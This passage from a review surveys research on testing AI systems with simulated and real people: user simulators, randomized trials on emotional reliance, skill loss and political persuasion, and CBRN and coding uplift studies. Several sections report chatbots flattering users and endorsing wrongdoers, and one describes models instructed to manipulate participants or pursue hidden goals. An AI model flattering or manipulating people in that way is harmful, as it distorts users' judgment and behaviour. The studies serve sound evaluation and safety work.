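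In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from those on which the agent never succeeded to those on which it always did. Participants recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of the 18 tasks with the same GPT-4o agent.

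To measure the error, the researchers took the gap between the human and simulated success rates at each level, ignored its sign, and averaged the gaps according to how many human attempts each level had:

error = Σ wᵢ · |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the share of human attempts at level i. A perfect simulation would have an error of zero. The error was 15.1 percentage points for American participants.

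Whether the agent did better with simulated customers or real people depended on the task. On the hardest tasks, it succeeded 0% of the time with simulated customers but 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. The study's design explains part of this pattern. The researchers grouped the tasks by simulated success rate, so in the 0% group the agent's success rate with people could only be the same or higher. Each task was run five times, so some tasks will also have scored 0% by chance.

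The simulation was more accurate on the overall average. Simulated success averaged 50%, because the design gave equal weight to levels from 0% to 100%, and the agent averaged 45.2% with Americans. The two averages were close because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. A developer relying on the simulation would have overestimated overall success by about five points, but would often have been wrong about which tasks cause trouble.

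The average also hid a difference between groups of Americans. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts with white speakers of Standard American English, with a calibration error of 11.7 points, and in 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an error of 20.3 points. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure came from only 22 people. The difference between the dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A company that tested only with simulated customers would not have learned that its agent served one group much worse than another.

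Conversations with simulated and real customers also failed for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with real ones. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the real ones, in which people misread instructions or carried out only part of them. A developer who relied on the simulation might therefore work on the agent's own errors when the agent more often needs to cope with confused customers.

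Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, covered more of the benchmark. They had 451 people, mostly English speakers in the United States, attempt all 165 shop and airline tasks with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and compared these people with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the top ones.

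Differences in the transcripts may explain this. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might begin by saying only that they needed help with a return. Simulators also seldom expressed anger when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent.

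They combined such comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. For each measured behaviour, with rate M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

2 · min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

A behaviour scores 100 when the simulator and people show it at equal rates. GPT-4o's politeness scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. The index averages the scores for four groups of these behaviours with two measures of how closely the simulator matched people, one for task success and one for ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, so ordinary variation between people explains only a small part of the simulator's shortfall.

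Developers had trained four of the simulators specifically to imitate users or behave like humans. The agent still succeeded less often with these simulators than with people, which the researchers attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions.

Simulators were also poor judges of the agent's service. When GPT-5.1 rated conversations that people had held, it overstated the agent's overall quality by 18% of the rating scale. The benchmark's pass-or-fail results did not match people's views either. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the benchmark as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these people may have been wrong, since a customer can't see whether the database is correct. But the mismatch means that making simulated customers more realistic would not be enough for the benchmark to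 measure customers' experience.

In both studies, people played customers with assigned goals. Customers with their own money at stake might be more careful or more impatient. Both teams also kept the agent fixed for their main results, so they showed that simulators often get an agent's success rate wrong but did not show whether simulators would misrank two competing agents, which is often what a developer needs to know.

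### Simulated reliance and disagreement

Task success is only loosely related to the harms that concern safety researchers, while over-reliance is more closely related. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared language models with the people in an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I. In that experiment, 50 people saw a question and the beginning of an AI system's answer, then decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. They relied on 83% to 90% of answers with a confident opening, such as "I'm certain it's", depending on the topic, but on only 6% to 15% of answers that began with strong doubt.

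Wang and Hu gave the same 90 questions to several open models. The smallest never relied on an answer. Phi 3.5 relied on answers too often, including at least 66% of the doubtful ones in every subject. The best model, Mistral Small, was off by 22.5 points on average. It relied on 33% to 53% of the confident answers, far fewer than people did, so a safety evaluator who used it would have greatly underestimated how readily people accept a confident answer.

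A simulator that got the overall level of reliance wrong could still be useful if it got the differences between conditions right. Mistral Small relied more on confident answers than on doubtful ones, as people do, though the difference was much too small. It was worse at predicting how reliance varied with the subject of the question. People relied on confident answers about mathematics 6.8 points more often than on those about law. Across all such comparisons between subjects, Mistral Small's average error was 8.3 points, while assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of only 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that a second human study of the same size would differ from the first by about 3.5 points.

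This comparison depends on one small human study, and Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which questions went with which openings. They also didn't test any models from the leading commercial laboratories, so their results provide little evidence of what the best current models could do.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested recent commercial models. The study matters for sycophancy benchmarks in which a simulated user disagrees with the model to see whether it gives in. Huang took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Simulators then wrote the user's next message, and a language model judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back.

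| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| gpt-6-luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Real users pushed back more when the assistant disagreed with them, but Luna, the main simulator in the study, did not. Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was correct, and sometimes disputed the opinion it was supposed to hold. A sycophancy test with Luna as the user would therefore pressure the assistant mostly when the assistant was wrong, and would reveal little about whether the assistant abandons a correct answer because the user is annoyed.

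The other three responded to disagreement more as people do but pushed back far too often. Huang ran the Claude models on only 200 conversations, and in a separate check the judge missed many disagreements. Real users also leave after a challenge more often than simulated ones, and the main comparison includes only those who replied. Even so, the simulators differ so much that researchers should not assume a result from one holds for another.

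### The case for simulated participants

There is a strong practical case for simulated users because they have much of the speed of benchmarks and can reveal problems that single prompts miss. It is often fairer to compare them with having no user at all than with real people. Zhou and colleagues, who documented many of the simulators' faults, still recommend them for fast experiments and broad comparisons of models.

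Some simulations have matched people fairly well. Wang and Hu cite Argyle and colleagues, whose models approximated how subgroups answered surveys when given demographic descriptions, and Park and colleagues, whose simulated individuals reproduced some survey answers and experimental results. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Park team based these individuals on two-hour interviews with a thousand people, which suggests that detailed information about a person improves a simulation. But this method still begins with a large study of people, and a good match on survey answers doesn't establish that a simulator will hold a realistic conversation about chest pain.

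Better instructions might also fix the faults. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the error for some of the worst-served groups by telling the simulator to be less polite. Other attempts improved some measures but worsened others. When Wang and Hu gave Phi 3.5 a range of personalities, its error in overall reliance fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error in the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2. Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions based on their own findings and tried them on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's behaviours became more human-like, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

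More capable models will not necessarily solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic as simulated users. A plausible reason is that developers train assistants to be knowledgeable, patient and clear, while real users are often none of these. Future attempts to train models specifically to imitate users may work better than the four that Zhou and colleagues tested.

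The main objection to replacing participants with simulated users is that evaluators cannot know how large a simulator's error is without studying people doing the same task. They also cannot measure the error once and subtract it from later results, because it varies with the task, the group of users and the simulator.

Using simulated participants to pilot a study avoids much of this objection. Hazra and colleagues use them to find badly worded questions before researchers recruit anyone. Their system creates 50 varied characters, has each reason through a draft questionnaire, and looks for questions they interpret differently. In one example, a survey asked how often people had come across AI-generated content. Some simulated participants answered "rarely" because they doubted that they could recognise it. The question mixed up how much such content people saw with how much they noticed.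 A researcher can confirm that flaw by rereading the question, whether or not the simulated answers resemble those of real people.

In a comparison with pilot studies with people, the system produced more new and useful criticisms at a similar or lower cost. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, had 12 social scientists rerun published experiments with simulated participants. They too found it useful to try out a procedure before collecting data, but stressed that the results could not replace evidence from people.

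Simulation also has an ethical advantage when a realistic study could harm its participants. Evaluators should not send suicidal teenagers to an untested chatbot to find out whether it gives dangerous replies, but they can have a model write messages that such a teenager might send and read the chatbot's replies. Researchers cannot directly check the simulation against people in these cases, where it is needed most. They could compare it with existing records of real conversations or ask clinicians whether the messages are realistic.

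### Uses that the evidence supports

Simulated users are most reliable for finding failures. If a chatbot tells a simulated patient with a brain haemorrhage to lie down in a dark room, it has given dangerous advice, and evaluators need only confirm that a real patient could plausibly write the same messages. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that a system is safe, because the simulated customers and patients in these studies were usually clearer and more cooperative than real people. A system that does well with them may still fail with somebody who is vague or impatient.

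Estimates of how often something happens need to be checked against results from real people. Zhou and colleagues make a reasonable proposal that developers use simulators to compare agents on the full set of tasks, then have people attempt a smaller set that covers each area and includes both easy and hard tasks. Developers should report whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues' results are a reason to include people who speak and write in different ways, because a check with only one group could miss the largest errors.

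The evidence does not support using simulated participants to measure what AI does to people's beliefs, skills or dependence. Of these studies, Wang and Hu's comes closest to that purpose, and their simulators failed at a single decision that takes a few seconds. None of the studies tested whether a simulated user changes over weeks of conversation as a person might.

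## Randomized experiments on how AI changes its users

Researchers have begun to run randomized controlled trials with real users to find out how AI changes their beliefs, skills and attachments. Bo and colleagues note that such trials remain rare because they are expensive. The largest so far concern emotional reliance, flattery, loss of skill and persuasion.

### How the experiments work

As in the medical-advice trial, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of an AI system, or to no AI at all. What they can learn depends on the comparison. If everyone in a trial uses a chatbot and only its voice differs, researchers can measure how the voice affects people, but not whether chatbots make people lonely.

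Researchers usually measure outcomes with validated scales, which are questionnaires that earlier studies have checked against other evidence. A common loneliness scale asks people how often they feel left out. People may not notice or admit a change in themselves, so many researchers also record behaviour, such as whether somebody signs a petition or solves a problem.

Most of these teams also preregistered their studies, publishing their planned outcomes and analyses before collecting data, so they could not try dozens of analyses and report only the one that gave a favorable result. Any analysis they added later counts as exploratory.

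To compare results across different scales, researchers often divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The result is Cohen's d:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

An effect of 0.2 is small by convention. It means the average person in one group would rank at about the 58th percentile of the other.

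### Emotional reliance

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to a text chatbot, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

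At equal levels of use, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The differences in dependence were 0.07 and 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who talked about whatever they liked.

Users of the text chatbot did slightly worse than users of the two voice versions, though an evaluator who read only the transcripts would probably have expected the text chatbot to be the safest of the three. About 47% of its messages were empathetic, compared with 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the neutral one, and it reminded people of the value of human company more often than either voice did.

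This result is weaker than it looks because the voices made people talk for longer, with an average of 6.16 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.35 for text. When researchers compare people with equal use, the groups are no longer formed purely by chance. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of chatting, so they could have missed any change in that week.

People who used the chatbot longest each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the month. But participants chose how long to talk, so people who were already lonely may have talked more. Average loneliness fell a little over the month, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this could be due to holidays or the season, since no group went without a chatbot.

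Kirk, Davidson and colleagues controlled the chatbot's personality more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They made five versions of Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, using a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in befriending the user. In a preregistered trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial.

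People liked the warm chatbots less as time went on but became more attached to them. After the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations was on average 6 points higher with the warm versions, and this gap grew over the month. People who had talked to a warm version also expressed more interest in AI companionship in future.

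Kirk and colleagues then looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. The pattern was about four percentage points more common among people who talked to a warm chatbot than among those who talked to a cold one, or about one additional case for every 23 people. That difference would matter a great deal across millions of users. But the researchers defined this pattern themselves from participants' ratings, and it is not a clinical diagnosis.

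The trial found no effect of warmth on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect. But the trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it does not show that a month with either kind is harmless.

The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Moderately warm versions got the most goodbyes, but warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. The behavioural evidence for attachment is therefore less clear than the questionnaire evidence.

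From tests of the model alone, researchers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which version was riskiest. The chatbot became steadily warmer as the steering vector got stronger, but users' attachment peaked at a moderate setting and fell at the strongest one. Ratings from a single conversation, which developers often use to train models, would not have shown how quickly the chatbot's appeal faded.

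Both trials lasted only a month and involved little use each day. Even the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' study averaged under 28 minutes a day. The trials therefore provide little evidence about people who seek out a companion app and talk to it for hours.

### Flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 models and found that, on average, they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

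The test showed that flattery is common but did not measure whether it affects people. The researchers therefore ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real dispute of their own in an eight-turn chat with a flattering or a critical chatbot. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery compared with criticism, on seven-point scales.

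| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, replies in a warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, replies presented as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own dispute, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own lives than about a story. Researchers who had used only imagined disputes would have expected real ones to show effects about twice as large or larger.

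Neither a neutral tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI system protected them from flattery, which is useful for developers to know. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that AI-written messages moved people's views on policies by 9.74 points out of 100, and that labelling the messages as AI-generated made no significant difference. A test of the model could not have predicted these results, since they depend on how readers use what they know about the source.

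Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to return for advice after receiving them. A developer who evaluated the model by user ratings would therefore have rewarded the harmful behaviour.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, and the effect of flattery compared with no advice could be smaller. The main outcomes were intentions that people reported straight after one exchange. There is some evidence from behaviour, as 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. But this analysis was exploratory, and nobody checked whether the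 disputes were settled.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same paper that they asked participants in the live experiment about relatively minor conflicts, rather than the most serious situations, to avoid distressing them. This was a reasonable precaution, but the results cannot show how flattery affects somebody who is considering leaving a marriage or has begun to lose touch with reality.

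Steve Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025 that sycophantic AI makes people's attitudes more extreme and increases overconfidence. Based on that work, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) predicted that even an unmodified chatbot would make people more confident in their guesses, and tested this with 557 people who had to discover a hidden rule. Such a task has an advantage over personal disputes because researchers know the right answer and can tell whether any extra confidence is justified.

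### Loss of skill

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how a coding assistant affects the programmers who use it, which benchmarks of program correctness don't measure. Fifty-two developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could ask for help from a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

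The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it (d = 0.74). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all 26 developers with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

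Recordings of the participants' screens showed large differences in how they used the assistant. Four people who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more with any tool.

Keeping the comparison group away from AI was difficult. In the first pilot study, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings only reduced this to 25%. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform where they could record screens. An experiment without such checks would probably underestimate AI's effect, because many people in the "no AI" group would have used it.

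*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler skill with many more people. In the first experiment, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout (d = −0.45). The AI users also skipped more problems, which the researchers took as a sign that they were giving up sooner.

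This first experiment was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and weak students could meet that threshold by copying the assistant's answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and 3% of the group with it, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, the researchers based exclusions on a short test given before the AI appeared. The difference shrank to 71% against 77% (d = −0.20), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

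The corrected result is more trustworthy and still shows a negative effect. But the session lasted about 15 minutes, and participants' pay did not depend on their answers. The AI group may also have had less practice by the time of the test. Liu and colleagues worry about what years of use might do to people's abilities, but a short experiment cannot show whether the effect builds up or disappears after a day of working alone.

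Some studies found no clear loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), programmers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, scored 7.27 out of 15 on a test of how well they understood the code, compared with 7.86 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports average scores of 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without, both close enough to the maximum to leave little room for a difference. These findings do not necessarily conflict with Shen and Tamkin's, because both studies tested whether participants understood particular code, while Shen and Tamkin tested whether people had learned something new.

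*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* also shows that questionnaires alone can miss extra mental effort. Participants' reaction times, a standard measure of mental workload, were 11.2% slower when they had AI help, but they did not report a significantly different workload or level of difficulty.

Shen and Tamkin's paper appeared in January 2026 but tested a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, whereas many programmers now use agents that write whole programs with little discussion. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a greater loss of knowledge, because users no longer have to think about what to ask. This is plausible, but testing it would require a new experiment.

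### Persuasion and manipulation

The largest experiments on AI users concern political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade them of a given position in conversations averaging nine minutes. The control groups had no persuasive conversation.

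The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.76 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.62 for an older version. Training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only an estimated 1.59 points, so how a developer refines a model after its main training may matter more than its size. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear, added less than one point. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained.

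Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims in a conversation, but the changes that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. A later experiment suggests that evaluators could count the claims in a model's output to estimate how well it changes people's opinions, but not how well it changes what they do.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, a conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The fact-based approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting people to sign. Across the chatbot versions tested, changes in opinion were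 at most weakly correlated with signatures (r = 0.05 and r = 0.18 in the two studies).

These correlations come from only 15 versions of the chatbot in the first study and eight in the second, and those eight had fairly similar effects on signing. The studies could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Even so, the correlations are a strong reason to measure behaviour directly rather than infer it from opinions.

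Google DeepMind has used experiments of this kind to evaluate a model for release. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to a model told to use particular manipulative tactics, and others to a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive them. A control group read information cards that favoured one side. Participants then reported their views and decided whether to commit money to their choice.

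The model changed participants' beliefs and behaviour, and the results differed by country and by topic (health, finance and public policy). How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was, which supports Ibrahim and colleagues' point about counting manipulative replies. Akbulut and colleagues' measure of success also has a weakness, because it counts every change of mind, including those caused by honest arguments. The researchers also kept the possible harm small because they considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment.

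A model's persuasiveness can also change with its reputation, even if its replies stay the same. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued against common misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

All these participants had agreed to take part, and most were paid to read or listen to a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that it may be hard to hold people's attention outside a paid survey. Researchers also can't predict an election by adding up the individual effects, because rival campaigns could use the same models and cancel out some of each other's gains. But a model that gave millions of people the same false claim could damage public debate in ways that no experiment on separate individuals would detect.

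### How many participants an experiment needs

A trial that is too small can miss a real harm, so researchers decide in advance how large an effect they want to detect. They usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of finding an effect in either direction when there is none (a two-sided test).

For a difference between two averages, these choices give

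people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. To detect a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a study needs 15.7 / 0.04, or about 393 people per group. Halving the effect to 0.1 quadruples the required group size to about 1,570.

For a harm that a person either suffers or does not, the formula uses the rates p₁ and p₂ in the two groups:

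people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose a chatbot doubles the rate of a serious mental health crisis from 0.1% to 0.2% during the trial. Each group would then need 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 people. The table shows how quickly the required sample grows as a harm becomes rarer.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Averages 0.5 standard deviations apart | 63 |
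| Averages 0.2 standard deviations apart | 393 |
| Harm affecting 20% instead of 10% | 197 |
| Harm affecting 2% instead of 1% | About 2,300 |
| Harm affecting 0.2% instead of 0.1% | About 23,500 |

These figures help interpret the null results above. Shen and Tamkin planned their study to detect an effect of 0.85 standard deviations, which requires about 22 people per group. With 26 per group, they had little chance of detecting a modest gain in speed, so the assistant may still have saved some time. Liu and colleagues' second experiment had about 300 people per group. The difference in skipping was 0.10 standard deviations, and they would have needed about five times as many people to reliably detect it.

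Randomized experiments therefore work well for modest but common effects, such as a small drop in test scores or a slight increase in attachment, but poorly for rare and severe harms. To study the crisis in the example, researchers would need about 47,000 people, some 23 times as many as Kirk and colleagues followed for a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more than that in 2025, but most participants only had to take part in a short conversation.

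An ordinary trial in which nobody comes to serious harm is not reassuring either. If a trial of n people records no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which is 0.15% for a trial of 2,000 people. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million users would harm 150,000 of them. The real number could be higher still, because researchers have good ethical reasons to exclude the people most at risk.

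## Trials of what people can do with AI help

In an uplift study, researchers test whether AI makes people better at something an attacker would have to do, since they can't run a trial with a biological attack as the outcome.

One group does a task with an AI system and another does it without, usually with ordinary internet access. The difference between them estimates what the AI adds:

uplift = average performance with AI − average performance without AI

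If 30% of the people with AI complete the task and 20% of those without it do, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Researchers also report the ratio of the two rates, which here is 1.5. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI doesn't help in some of these trials, despite what the word "uplift" suggests.

### Why developers and governments use them

A chatbot that describes a dangerous procedure may add little if a search engine finds the same description. Developers' safety frameworks therefore tend to focus on how much a model helps a non-expert beyond what public tools already offer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon tested this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons before releasing a model. Experts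 sometimes rated the model's instructions as good as a specialist teacher's, but for most of the weapon types tested, the researchers could not confirm that people with the model wrote better plans than people without it.

According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in California and New York require developers to report their safety evaluations publicly. Government bodies in the EU, the UK and the US have discussed uplift studies as a way to evaluate models.

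For several years, developers could rely on knowledge tests, which are cheaper than trials, because a model that knew less biology than an expert was unlikely to turn a novice into one. That reasoning stopped applying in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The figure comes from a post by an organiser of a laboratory trial, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). But a high score doesn't show that a model can turn a novice into an expert, because the novice still has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the instructions by hand.

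By mid-2025, few developers had tested what people can do with AI help. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial, which had just 8 to 10 people in each group.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked four hours a day on five tasks that together model the skills needed to make a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The models ran without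 their usual safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help with fewer refusals.

The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%).

This is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Because so few people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard sample-size formula, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as they had.

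The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. They later pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models therefore probably gave novices modest help, and a very large effect is unlikely.

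Even this uncertain result was useful. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 27.0% of the AI group and 12.0% of the internet group to succeed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result. By then they had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not be the only cause.

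### Tests with written answers

Novices gained much more from AI in a study done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight biology benchmarks. Ten people without a scientific background spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with a scientific background and some programming experience worked on coding tasks. People with AI outperformed both those with only the internet and experts.

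The two results are compatible, because a novice can often pass a written test by handing in the model's answer, but in a laboratory somebody has to carry it out. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows movements that are hard to describe in text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

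Anthropic ran a harder written test in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. Biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to write a laboratory plan, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures it contained. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview users also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, but none of them produced a complete plan.

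Anthropic also had the model write five plans without a human partner, and these averaged 4.0 failures. Five runs are too few to show that people added nothing. But if models can do a written task alone as well as people can with a model's help, an uplift study of that task will add little to a direct test of the model. Trials with people will remain most informative where somebody has to do physical work or make decisions that the model can't.

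### A trial of experienced software developers

Uplift studies also cover legitimate work. Software development matters to safety researchers because AI that speeds up programming could speed up the development of AI itself. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years.

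The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. This meant that each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers could not easily explain the result. The researchers measured the effect as

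S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative value means that AI saved time. The tasks with AI took 34% longer in the raw data, but they happened to be slightly harder. After adjusting for the developers' own forecasts of difficulty, the researchers estimated that AI made the work 19% slower.

| Estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
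| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they worked on large projects they already knew very well. The gap between what they believed and what was measured is more important. After many hours of using AI, they still thought it had saved them time, so a survey alone would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

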